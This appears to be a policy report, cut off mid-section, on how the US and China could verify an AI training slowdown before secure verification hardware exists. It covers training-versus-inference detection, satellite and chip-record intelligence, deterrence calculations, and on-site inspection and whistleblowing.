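# Checking a US-China AI compute slowdown before secure verification hardware is ready

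## What a slowdown must prove, and why the equipment is not ready

AI compute verification means checking how another party uses its specialised AI chips. The idea comes from nuclear arms control, where governments use inspectors and instruments to confirm what they would not take on trust. The United States and China have no agreement to slow AI development, but interest in tools to verify one has grown. Amodo Design, an engineering firm that builds prototypes of these tools, reports in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that on 28 July 2026 leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on ways to deliberately pace frontier AI development. An agreement to halt training would depend on one narrow claim, that certain chips run finished models and train no new ones, and nobody can yet prove this to a hostile government.

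### Training and inference

An AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, together with the code that uses them. Training sets the weights. The chips run a batch of examples through the model, compare its output with the desired output, and calculate gradients, which indicate how to adjust each weight to reduce the error. They then adjust the weights and repeat the process many times. A large training run uses thousands of chips, which must keep exchanging gradients so that every copy of the model has the same weights.

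During inference, the chips run a request through the finished model without changing its weights. They produce the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

A slowdown might stop training but allow inference, because new capabilities come largely from training, while most of the everyday value comes from using the models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would prohibit large-scale training and permit inference. Governments would give up little of the present economy. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who favours a slowdown, told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that even AI frozen at today's level would change the world about as much as the internet did, over some 20 years.

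An inference-only rule slows the growth of capability but does not freeze it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists a known loophole: developers can move computation from training to deployment, where a finished model gets better results by working longer on each problem, without new weights. Inference also produces data for later training runs. The rule also has to cover which models run, because serving a model that someone trained in secret is still inference. Verifying it therefore means showing a rival that the monitored chips run approved models and do not train new ones.

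Training and inference look much alike from outside a building. They use the same chips, halls and power supply. Training draws high power for long stretches, but so does a busy inference service. Ansari notes that power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training even from climate simulation or financial modelling, and that no published study gives a false-alarm rate for the method.

More intrusive measurements do better, up to a point. Ansari reports classifiers that recognised training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, using readings from inside the cluster such as how busy each chip's cores were and how fast its memory moved data. The operators cooperated, and the task was to distinguish AI training from other kinds of computing. Nobody has systematically tested these classifiers against an operator who shapes the work to fool them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms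 to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a MIRI report, expect non-invasive classification to be difficult against a well-resourced state. They think classification becomes more feasible if the verifier gets temporary access to the code, which would provide correctly labelled examples for comparison. Sending a person into the hall adds little by itself, because a rack looks and sounds the same whether it is doing training or inference.

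### Declared chips and hidden chips

The prover is the side whose chips are under scrutiny, and the verifier is the side that wants evidence. In a US-China agreement, each country would be both. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft of a complete design, assumes the worst case, in which the prover is a government colluding with all its companies to break the rules and the verifier is a government trying to use inspections to steal the prover's secrets.

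The verifier must establish what the declared chips are doing and whether there are undeclared chips. Tools that help with one task usually do not help with the other. A device on a cable in a declared data centre cannot detect a warehouse of undeclared chips 500 kilometres away. A satellite photograph may reveal the warehouse, but not what its chips compute. Designers of monitoring equipment tend to acknowledge this limit. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which describes a device for recording the traffic in and out of a whole cluster, puts undeclared compute outside its scope.

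Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue in *How to Catch a GPU* that as dangerous models need less computing power, the search for hidden chips will fail before the monitoring of declared ones does. They reason that monitoring declared sites would become more expensive but still work, because every chip there is already watched and the verifier can insist on cutting power to the whole building if the monitoring proves inadequate. Hidden sites would get harder to find with each reduction, because a smaller site looks more like an ordinary building and there are many more ordinary buildings of that size. They reviewed eight proposals for international agreements and found that the proposals focus mostly on declared chips.

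The hidden share may be small at the start. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, the research group behind Kokotajlo's proposals, estimates the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. Kokotajlo estimates that about 99% of AI compute is in large sites that a country could declare. These estimates are not independent, since they come from the same group.

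US legislation has so far focused on where chips are. In 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Chip Security Act, which would require location tracking for exported advanced chips. Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* (2026) reports that a companion version went into the Senate's defence bill. Location tracking could help show that a chip is where its owner says it is, but not whether it is being used for training.

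### What "inference-only hardware" could mean

People use the phrase for several quite different things, and the differences matter for how long one would have to wait.

In the most literal sense, an inference-only chip is one designed to be bad at training. Training needs fast links to exchange gradients and extra memory to hold the state of the run, so a designer could cut back on both and still have a chip that serves models well. Verification would then mostly mean counting chips and confirming their type. Scher and Thiergart list inference-only chips among the things whose development has to start early. Ansari, drawing on earlier work, reports that chips with built-in networking limits do not exist. Even a finished design would not change the chips already installed, which can train models. New AI chips take years to design and manufacture, and longer to replace the old ones.

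Security functions inside the chip are further along, at least commercially. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, contains a trusted execution environment, a walled-off area that the machine's owner cannot read or alter and that can produce a signed statement of what code it is running. *Beyond Training* (2026) rates proof of inference from such environments as near-term and estimates that providers could comply with a mandate within two to three years. It also finds that the main commercial products do not yet offer this proof. Google's and Amazon's AI services do not make the function available to customers, and OpenAI and Anthropic do not document it.

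That estimate concerns a regulator dealing with companies. A rival government would be harder to convince, because it would have to believe that the chip's maker never gave the keys to its own government. Ansari says that enclaves good enough for this purpose still need research, that attacks can read secrets from power draw and timing, and that existing enclaves do not work across the many chips of a large job. Circuits that count a chip's operations are even further off. Ansari cites an estimate that they would take leading chip firms 18 months to four years of work, and that the new chips would take another four years to spread, for a total of five and a half to eight years.

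The other possibility is to add sealed devices to existing machines. The best-known design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, in which a small "guarantee processor" inside a tamper-proof enclosure monitors all data passing to and from the AI chip. It can count operations or compare the chip's memory with the job the owner declared. If someone forces the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys and can blow microscopic fuses. In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought that one version could probably go from design through testing in under two years, after which owners could retrofit it. In April 2026 Ansari described the whole approach as still in research, without a working prototype, and relayed the inventors' warning that high physical security could take several years. I wouldn't quite call this a failed forecast, because such estimates count from when the work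 is funded.

The AI Futures Project's scheme also relies on add-on equipment, but attaches it to racks and cables instead of single chips. In outline, devices on the cables record fingerprints of the traffic, and a separate server later reruns a random sample of the work to see whether it matches. The project's *Plan A* recommends a US-China deal, which its scenario dates to 2029. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, estimates that the technology is one to two years from ready. He contributed some of the writing to *Plan A* and has recommended grants to organisations building the equipment, so his estimate is well informed but comes from a supporter.

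"Ready" can mean a working system or a million monitored chips. By late 2026 the hardware projects were small. Amodo was building a pilot on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month plan by the start-up Lucid Computing to fit two servers with 16 H100s in total and let an independent team attack the result. Lucid calls this "not a treaty-grade verification stack" and says that scaling from two servers to a hundred thousand chips is an unsolved problem.

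Amodo's own progress report, as Lucid summarises it, shows good progress on the algorithms but much less on the supporting work. The security of the rerunning servers, the installation of the cable devices and the physical guarding of sites were all behind schedule, and nobody had begun trying to defeat the rerunning method. *Fides*, an open-source software testbed for the same scheme, counts only four of the report's 17 workstreams as active (its tally adds up to 18, so one item is probably misfiled). Public funding was mostly at the proposal stage, with IFP, a US think tank, recommending a federal consortium, shared test hardware and prizes.

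One to two years therefore looks plausible for a well-funded working system, but optimistic for equipment that a hostile government would rely on across a whole country. Kokotajlo's median guess for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028, and a government that shares this view cannot spend most of the remaining time waiting for devices, even if they take only one to two years. It would need an interim way to check compliance using what already exists. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report written on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, finds that existing hardware is enough to verify some agreements, though others would need major investment.

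### When cheating does not pay

No interim option will catch everything, so the useful test is whether it makes cheating a bad bet. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* takes its test from the cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell. Let *p* be the chance of detection, *C* the cost to the cheater of being caught and *G* the gain it expects from cheating. Deterrence holds when

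*p* × *C* > *G*.

If the penalty for getting caught (*C*) is five times the gain from cheating (*G*), any chance of detection (*p*) above 20% is enough to deter cheating. The verifier can raise *p* with better monitoring, raise *C* with a credible threat of retaliation, and lower *G* by limiting what a cheat can achieve. Lowering *G* may matter most, since a government that expects a decisive and permanent advantage will not be deterred by sanctions.

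The test suits a rival that has to stay hidden, because such a rival loses as soon as one attempt is discovered, and each further attempt adds to the risk. A rival that cheats openly can expel the inspectors and try any attack as often as it likes, limited only by its breakout time, the period it needs to gain a dangerous advantage while the other side responds. Suppose the verifier checks one job in a thousand at random and never errs. A covert cheater that runs 1,000 forbidden jobs then has a 63% chance of being caught at least once, and with 5,000 jobs the chance exceeds 99%. Because training takes a great many steps, checking a small random sample can be effective.

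This has two weaknesses. First, a state can build a copy of the monitoring equipment, practise on it in secret and use only the attacks that work reliably. Second, an alarm isn't proof of cheating. Software faults and stray bit flips also produce mismatches, and a full system would screen millions of jobs a day, according to the draft, so one false alarm per million jobs would mean several a day. If the cheater can pass off a real detection as a malfunction, the relevant *p* is the chance that the verifier both notices the mismatch and believes the alarm is real. If the verifier treats every fault as a violation, the agreement collapses. The two sides would have to settle in advance how an alarm leads to further disclosure and then to a verdict.

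Sampling does not cover chips the verifier has never seen. Deterring their use depends on the chance of finding the site where they are hidden and on how much that site could accomplish. The AI Futures Project calculates that a project on the hidden 1.5% of chips would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. That time would shrink as algorithmic progress reduces the computing power needed for dangerous models.

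### An invented country and five measures

To compare the options in the same units, take an invented country. All its figures are illustrative.

| Item | Figure |
|---|---|
| Declared chips | 1,000,000, in 20 sites of 50,000 |
| Cost per chip, all-in | $40,000 |
| Value of the declared stock | $40 billion |
| Rental price | $2 per chip-hour |
| Rental value of the declared stock | $48 million a day, about $17.5 billion a year |
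| Undeclared chips | 10,000, worth $400 million |

The country's chip stock is a realistic size. Koopmanschap and Barten give a world total of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, so the country holds about a twentieth of them. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that the rented clusters Chinese companies could use for frontier training in November 2026 were equivalent to roughly 1.2 million H100s.

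The hidden stock is 1% of the total, which is close to the limit of reliable satellite detection. Koopmanschap and Barten put that limit at about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, and a careful cheater would split the chips among smaller buildings to stay below it. That 1% could still be dangerous. If each chip performs about 10^15 operations a second at its peak and 40% of that is useful work, 10,000 chips complete 10^25 operations in about a month. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more operations than that poses systemic risk.

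This report compares every option on five measures, four of which are defined here. *What is seen* covers which of the two questions the option helps to answer and how likely it is to expose a given cheat. *What is missed* is the amount of cheating that could go undetected, measured in chips or in the training speed still possible. *Secrets exposed* are what the prover reveals even when everyone complies, such as weights, training methods, customers' data or the layout of a military site. *Lead time* is the time from the decision to use the option until it works at all 20 sites. The working draft's target for its own system is weeks or months.

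The cost of verification includes equipment, staff and lost chip-hours. One idle site loses $2.4 million worth of chip-hours a day. According to the draft, political and commercial acceptance will probably depend on keeping the cost of verification below 10% of the cost of the hardware, and ideally below 1%. For the invented country, those ceilings are $4 billion and $400 million. Kokotajlo estimates that purpose-built verification hardware would add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. That would be $40 million to $400 million here, if retrofitting an old site costs no more than equipping a new one.

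## Satellites, espionage and chip records

Intelligence gathering is the only interim option that doesn't need the other side's permission, and it is the main way to find chips a rival has not declared. A state can photograph the rival's territory from orbit, trace chips through sales and customs records, intercept messages, recruit informants and break into computers. The satellites and agencies already exist, so an agreement could rely on them from its first day, although they are good at finding only large buildings and often miss small ones.

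### National technical means

Arms-control treaties use the phrase "national technical means" for a state's own satellites and other remote sensors. The 1972 US-Soviet agreements on missile defences and long-range missiles made these the official way to check compliance. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's sensors or defeat them by deliberate concealment. START I, the 1991 treaty that cut long-range nuclear weapons, also restricted encrypting the radio data that missiles send during tests. These rules protected observation from a distance but did not legalise recruiting agents or stealing documents.

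*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) uses the term more broadly, for any method a state can apply without the suspected state's approval, including energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence and tips from insiders. It suggests that an AI agreement could borrow START's non-interference rule. A ban on concealment might be even more useful, because disguising a data hall as a factory would itself break the agreement, and the accuser would not have to prove what the chips were for.

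Proving what a facility was for was hard even in nuclear arms control. In 1983 US satellites photographed a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The missile-defence treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outwards. The Soviet government insisted that this one would track spacecraft, and admitted the violation only in 1989. The Americans could at least cite the radar's position and direction as evidence, whereas nothing comparable is visible from outside a data centre.

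### What satellites can recognise

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat that must be removed from the building. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the research group finds and measures AI data centres for its public catalogue. Its analysts look for rows of cooling units with fans on top, diesel backup generators and an electrical substation, because a warehouse or factory rarely has all three. In China, a plain rectangular building often covers the substation, but the cables leading out of it are still visible.

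The cooling equipment changes with the size of the site, and Koopmanschap and Barten worked out where it stops being distinctive.

| Chips (H100-equivalents) | Power | Cooling visible outside | Similar-looking buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant | Few, for a building of only about 2,000 m² |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on the roof or a pad | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, mid-size offices |
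| 100 | 0.1 MW | Small air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container | Very many; 43% of US commercial buildings have such units |

The evidence for a 10 MW limit is thin. It comes from one image classifier, which found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below it. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single open analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. The limit could also be too optimistic. Epoch AI reports that Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious cooling fans outside but can house tens of thousands of chips. It expects the design to become less practical as chips are packed more densely, but a government hiding a site could spread them out.

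Infrared cameras add a second signal, because fans are easier to hide than heat. Wasil and colleagues also list ways to evade infrared detection, such as building underground or pumping the heat into a large body of water. A rough calculation suggests that water would work well, since ten megawatts would warm a river flowing at 100 cubic metres a second by about 0.02°C, far too little to stand out.

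Electricity records can help identify a data centre because its demand stays high and flat day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. But some other users, such as cryptocurrency mines, also have flat demand. Koopmanschap and Barten point to 137 known mines in the United States, with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 MW, and a cheater could plausibly pass off a data centre as any of them. Getting the records requires the utility's cooperation or a spy. Wasil and colleagues note that a cheater could put the data centre inside a power plant, where its consumption would never appear on a customer's bill.

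Construction records help mainly in open countries. US data centres usually need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application may list every generator and include the building plans. Chinese analysts can download many of these files, but much less is available to American analysts studying China. The same monitoring rights would therefore not give both governments the same knowledge of each other's data centres.

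### A Huawei site, step by step

Huawei's campus at Horinger, near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia, is one of the large Chinese sites in the catalogue. Huawei has disclosed information about it, so the work was to measure the site rather than to find it by satellite.

Analysts first establish which buildings are running. Epoch AI judged from an image dated 18 August 2026 that Building 5 in the campus's South Zone was operating, because the structure was complete and some of the cooling-tower fans showed coloured streaks. Spinning fans leave these streaks because satellites typically record different colours at slightly different moments. Building 6 was still under construction.

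The next step turns cooling equipment into electrical power. Epoch AI fitted a model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, which predicts a unit's capacity from its type, its size and the number and width of its fans. The power of the computing equipment, called IT power, then follows:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead corrects for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. Dividing IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network, gives the number of chips. Analysts usually have to infer the type of chip from what the owner was buying at the time.

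Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated in November 2026, combines this method with company disclosures and data on chip availability. It estimates that Horinger has 170 MW of IT power and uses Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C chips, with the computing power of about 81,000 H100s. It estimates the capital cost at $6.4 billion.

Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For Horinger, that means about 120 to 240 MW. If the chip types are right, the site has between 58,000 and 113,000 H100-equivalents, and uncertainty about the chip types would widen that range. The margin of error at this one site is several times the invented country's whole hidden stock. A cheater could therefore put 10,000 undeclared chips inside a declared building without being detected by satellite, and finding them would require an on-site count.

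Epoch AI's estimates can be much closer when there are documents to check them against. At a Google site in Omaha, it estimated 210.5 MW of cooling from the fans, almost exactly the capacity stated in a permit. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* gives three estimates for Elon Musk's data centre in Memphis: about 830 MW from the chips, 850 MW from the cooling and 900 MW from the generators. The chip figure relies on a company filing to investors. Misidentifying equipment can ruin an estimate. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got 1.5 GW, an impossible figure for a building of that size.

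The Chinese and American sites also differ in energy efficiency, which affects how easy their chips would be to hide. Horinger uses about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent and, on Epoch AI's current totals, Colossus 2 uses about 0.85. A hidden site with the computing power of 10,000 H100s would need about 21 MW with Huawei's chips, well above the satellite limit, but only about 8.5 MW with the newest Nvidia chips. A Chinese cheater would therefore do best to hide its foreign chips and declare its domestic ones.

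The catalogue lists 99 sites, mostly in the United States. Epoch AI estimates that they hold 46% of the world's AI computing power, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Most of the rest is probably not hidden. The group prioritizes large sites and acknowledges that many sites under 100 MW could together hold a significant amount.

### Following the chips on paper

A state can also count how many chips were made and subtract the ones it can locate. Few companies make advanced AI chips, so the production count is fairly accurate. Koopmanschap and Barten report that public data links 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to specific companies. They think further work could reduce the number without a known owner to about a million. But inspectors can't determine which building a chip is in just from knowing who bought it.

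Smuggling makes the subtraction much less reliable for China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate combines two methods. The first uses indictments and press investigations to count chips that allegedly left legitimate supply chains, and corrects for undetected cases. The second multiplies the number of black-market dealers in China by their typical sales. The two medians, 530,000 and 700,000, are fairly close, but each has a very wide range.

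Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing what share of smuggling investigators detect. Epoch AI assumes they detect between 10% and 80%, with a median of 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. The resulting range is 1.3 million chips wide, which is more than the invented country's entire declared stock and too wide for anyone to find 10,000 missing chips by subtraction.

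Records are better at producing leads. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia's own check of its sites found equipment equivalent to about 86,000. Investigators looking for the 50,000 missing chips can start from a company, a supplier and a set of dates. C4ADS (2026), a US non-profit that investigates illicit networks, traced 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China. Together the shipments were worth only $13.4 million, or about 335 chips at the invented country's price of $40,000 each. A patient investigator can therefore follow very small quantities once they have a lead.

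An agreement would improve the available records, because both governments could order their chip companies to disclose theirs. Smuggled chips would still be a problem, since those records do not show where chips go after a front company takes delivery. But many smuggled chips are probably in ordinary commercial data centres, whose owners hid the purchase from American customs but do not intend to train anything forbidden. Waiving penalties for owners who declare smuggled chips could reveal more of them than years of investigation, although Washington would dislike rewarding the smugglers.

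### Learning what a known site computes

Once a site is known, satellites can track its growth and perhaps confirm that its cooling fans have stopped after a shutdown, but they cannot distinguish training from inference. Epoch AI adds that one data centre can run many jobs for several users at once, so even an exact chip count does not show the size of any training run.

Human sources and cyber espionage are the only methods a state can use on its own that can help much with this question. An engineer who schedules jobs on the cluster knows which ones update a model's weights. An intruder in the company's network could copy the job schedule or the training code. Intercepted messages may reveal chip orders, or a group of researchers who have all moved to the same unlisted address. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), counts national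 intelligence, which could contribute to every part of the task, as one of six largely independent layers of verification. It classes satellite images as a less robust supplement.

Baker and colleagues also say it is unclear how effective intelligence is. Outsiders don't know how many sources US agencies have inside Chinese AI companies, or how many China has inside American ones. IFP recommends that US agencies improve their collection and analysis on foreign AI development. A covert project would also take precautions. It could keep its network off the internet, employ few people, tell each of them little, and plant false logs for intruders to find.

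Cyber espionage also exposes far more information than an agreement would require. An intruder who can read the job schedule may also be able to reach the model weights, and the victim cannot tell which the intruder wanted. Each side would have good reason to treat the other's checking as theft and strengthen its defences, which would make the checking less effective. A treaty can protect satellites from interference, but it is hard to imagine one that requires a government to leave its AI companies open to hackers.

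### How much could stay hidden

The AI Futures Project is the most optimistic of these sources about finding chips. Astral Codex Ten explains the reasoning behind the project's 98.5% estimate: most chips are in giant data centres with enormous power supplies, and the rest can be traced through customer records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, the main manufacturer of advanced chips.

AI Futures Project's separate analysis of covert projects estimates that a competent Chinese effort could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (an 80% confidence interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. It assumes that the diversion starts a year before the deal and that the United States carries out the project's recommended policies competently. The second assumption is generous, since *AI 2040*, the scenario the analysis belongs to, is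 by its own description primarily a recommendation and not a prediction.

Scott Alexander applies the 98.5% to China's own chips, but the range of 0.1% to 1.4% refers to the world's. Based on Epoch AI's smuggling figures, China had roughly 9% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If that share still holds, the range equals between 1% and 16% of China's stock. With a present world total of 20.2 million chips, it would mean about 20,000 to 280,000 hidden chips, which is above the invented country's 10,000.

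Koopmanschap and Barten are more cautious about single sites. They conclude that if a government actively conceals its facilities, nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although a site at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. Thomas Larsen, a co-author of the scenario, wrote for the AI Futures Project in July 2026 that many on the team had different intuitions about covert projects and that substantial uncertainty remained.

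These estimates are also for a long agreement, in which intelligence agencies have years to find a hidden site. The project's best guess is that a covert effort has only about a 10% chance of reaching AI better than top human experts undetected before 2040. But an interim agreement might have to work for only a year or two. If the agencies had a 15% chance of finding a given site each year, their chance of finding it within ten years would be about 80%. Their chance in the first year, though, would be below the 20% needed for deterrence when the loss from getting caught is five times the gain from cheating. However, a quick agreement would give a cheater less time to divert chips beforehand.

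### What 10,000 hidden chips could train

In a year, with the same assumptions about speed and useful work as before, the invented country's hidden chips complete

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 1.3 × 10^26 operations.

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. The hidden site could do that much computing in less than ten months. That estimate assumes each chip performs 10^15 operations per second, which is roughly an H100's speed with 16-bit numbers. The site might need only about five months with 8-bit numbers, because the chip is about twice as fast with them, and Epoch AI believes most frontier training runs use them.

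The site would also exceed most of the proposed legal limits. Koopmanschap and Barten found that four of the eight proposals they reviewed set strict ceilings on training, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. The hidden chips would reach the lowest ceiling in three days and the highest in about eight years.

A 1% leak is hard to call harmless under an agreement that stops training. The hidden 1% of the world's chips may be doing all the training there is, so the risk depends on the absolute number of operations they perform. Such a small share would be reassuring if everyone else kept training at full speed, because the covert project would then fall further behind every year.

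The hidden site would not necessarily win, because the final training run is only part of the work. Developers also use computing power on experiments, failed runs and tests. Kaplan himself says compute is still "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The AI Futures Project found that a covert project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage, which is much harder than producing one strong model. Larsen's best guess is that a tenfold cut in research computing makes AI's self-accelerating progress about six times slower, with an 80% confidence interval of 3.5 to 8. If the same rule applied to a second tenfold cut, a project with a hundredth of the chips would progress about 36 times more slowly. At the ends of Larsen's range the figure would be about 12 or 64, so the estimate of more than a decade is uncertain.

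The covert project could also build on existing models. Larsen lists weight theft as an open problem, along with distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers. A project that stole a frontier model could use all 1.3 × 10^26 operations to improve it. Kaplan also wrote that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capabilities, and algorithms are easier to steal or copy than chips. I would treat a hidden 1% as enough to produce a dangerous model within about a year, but probably not enough to overtake a rival that notices and resumes training.

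### Evidence that is hard to show

Intelligence is the least disruptive option for the invented country. No chips stand idle and nobody installs anything, so it costs the prover almost nothing. The verifier pays for the satellites, analysts and agents. Even private firms can afford satellite images. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that SemiAnalysis, a research company, already sells an analysis of data centres based partly on them.

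Intelligence is hard to act on publicly because revealing the evidence can expose its source. If the best evidence is a report from an engineer inside the project, publishing it could get the engineer killed. If it is a stolen log file, publishing it reveals the break-in, and the other side fixes the vulnerability. Baker and colleagues list the difficulty third parties have in checking such evidence among the main drawbacks of intelligence. This weakens deterrence, because allies will hesitate to join in punishing a violation they cannot check. A government can sometimes get around this by using a secret tip to choose where to point a satellite and then publishing only the picture. That works for a large site with visible cooling towers, but a photograph of an ordinary warehouse would not persuade other countries of a violation.

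False accusations are a risk because ordinary buildings would far outnumber hidden sites. Suppose the invented country splits its 10,000 hidden chips among ten sites, and 10,000 other buildings have similar cooling equipment. A method that flags all ten sites and 1% of the other buildings would produce 110 alarms, 100 of them false. The verifier would need other evidence to narrow the list before accusing anyone.

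Even a carefully chosen suspect site can turn out to be harmless. In 1998, American officials suspected that North Korea was building a secret nuclear facility inside a mountain at Kumchang-ri. After months of negotiation, a US team visited in May 1999 and found empty tunnels. Satellites had detected the digging, but the US needed an on-site visit to establish what the site was.

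## Inspectors and auditors on site

In an August 2026 guest commentary for AI Frontiers, *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, Choussat and Khoja argue that site visits could do far more than settle doubts about one suspicious building. They propose that the United States and China place auditors inside each other's leading AI companies, and claim that a slowdown would then need no new technology.

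In what Choussat and Khoja call whole-lab inspection, auditors could read staff messages, work logs, code and compute telemetry, the running record of which jobs use which chips. They could also walk through offices and data centres and question employees about their work. They would see about as much as a company's own head of security, but control nothing. Choussat and Khoja expect the inspections to be quick to set up because the companies already keep these records. They write that most companies even record employees' screens and keystrokes. AI agents would search the material and pass anything suspicious to a person.

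The two address broader rules than a ban on training, such as limits on letting AI systems do AI research by themselves. Those rules require auditors to judge what a job is for. An inference-only rule is easier to audit because any job that changes a model's weights breaks it, whatever the job's purpose.

Choussat and Khoja argue that a secret training run would be very hard to hide from inspectors because it would appear in the job records, the code and the staff's messages. To find projects outside the inspected companies, they would count chips using the chipmakers' production and sales records, with satellite images and electricity data as a further check. Smuggling makes that count much less certain for China than they suggest.

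The case for on-site inspectors and auditors depends on four premises: secret training takes many people, some of them would reveal it or lie unconvincingly, auditors can understand the code they are shown, and no important site is closed to inspection.

### Counting and sealing the chips

The simplest inspection checks that declared chips are where their owner says they are. Scher and Thiergart describe a registry in which each country lists its AI data centres and the chips in them. Inspectors then visit and use serial numbers to look for a random sample of the listed chips. Scher and Thiergart rate this as feasible in under a year, if the governments allow access.

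Inspectors can check a site for missing chips by opening a fairly small sample of its servers. Each site in the invented country has 50,000 chips, or 6,250 servers if each server holds eight. If the owner has replaced the chips in 1% of the servers with dummies, inspectors who open 300 servers at random have a 95% chance of finding at least one dummy. If two inspectors need half an hour per server, a team of ten can finish in a week. With each server offline for an hour, the site loses about $4,800 worth of chip time in total.

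The inspectors also have to make sure nothing changes after they leave. They can install cameras facing the chips and watch the doors through which equipment enters and leaves. Seals show whether anyone has opened a server. *Verification for International AI Governance* mentions a cheap way to identify a chip with adhesive glitter and a photograph. The flakes settle in a random pattern that is very hard to copy, so on the next visit an inspector can check that the chip still matches its photograph.

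Inspectors would probably notice 10,000 undeclared chips inside a declared building, because the chips would require 1,250 additional servers, filling about 300 racks. To hide them, the owner would need a concealed room. Baker and colleagues suggest borrowing a practice from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors compare a nuclear facility with its plans, sometimes during construction, to rule out hidden rooms and pipes.

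On-site inspection doesn't show what the chips are computing, but it is worth starting early because the later options also need it. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* makes guards, access control and inspection a prerequisite for network taps, since someone has to confirm that the taps are on the right cables. *Article VII* of MIRI's draft treaty (If Anyone Builds It) lists inspectors and tamper-proof cameras first among its methods for checking how chips are used.

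### Interviews and protected whistleblowing

Baker and colleagues count interviews and whistleblower programmes as two more of their six layers. An interviewee may reveal a violation by accident, through an inconsistency or a bad lie, while a whistleblower reveals it deliberately. Both methods are cheap and need no new equipment.

An employee who knows nothing about a violation can help expose it. Suppose a company declares that a cluster spent March answering customers' requests. An engineer who maintained the cluster may remember that it was disconnected from the customer service for two weeks. Baker and colleagues outline a way to use such knowledge without revealing the company's secrets to inspectors. The company puts its declarations on a computer in a jointly guarded room, and the employee reads the parts about their work. A representative of each side supervises, but neither can see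 the screen. The verifier takes away only a hash, a short digital fingerprint, which proves that the employee read the same declaration the company gave elsewhere.

Whistleblowing is harder where the state punishes it. A government that watches its engineers may have compromised their phones and computers, so encrypted messages offer little protection. Baker and colleagues propose requiring companies to send their relevant employees on regular visits to a nearby building that the verifier guards. All of them go for the same length of time, so a visit doesn't identify anyone as an informer. Companies might leave out the people who know most, or send impostors. To detect this, inspectors can compare the visitors with publication records and social media, and test whether they know what their jobs require.

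Rewards and asylum could encourage people to speak. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, pays informants 10–30% of the fines that result from their tips. In the invented country, a reward of 10% of the hidden chips' value would be $40 million.

*Verification for International AI Governance* is much more sceptical. A government can choose loyal people, keep everyone else away from the secret, threaten relatives, and persuade employees that its spies will learn who talked. One remedy is to have each visitor answer only yes or no and have the verifier release only the total. That hides the individual, but a government could still threaten to punish the whole group for a single yes. The total would also contain errors. If 300 people visit four times a year and one answer in a thousand is a false yes, the verifier gets about one false alarm a year. A yes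 should therefore lead to an inspection rather than an accusation.

The Oxford report concludes that whistleblowing can work in relatively open settings, such as academic research in open societies, but not for militaries or secret government projects. An American engineer could report a violation at much less personal risk than a Chinese one, so the same rules would probably expose American cheating more easily than Chinese cheating. Washington would have reason to treat silence from Chinese employees as weak evidence of compliance.

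### How many people a secret run needs

Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors in the paper on OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 in Meta's Llama 3 paper and 1,254 in Google DeepMind's Gemini paper. The companies define contributors differently, and the lists probably leave out many people who would notice a violation, such as data-centre technicians.

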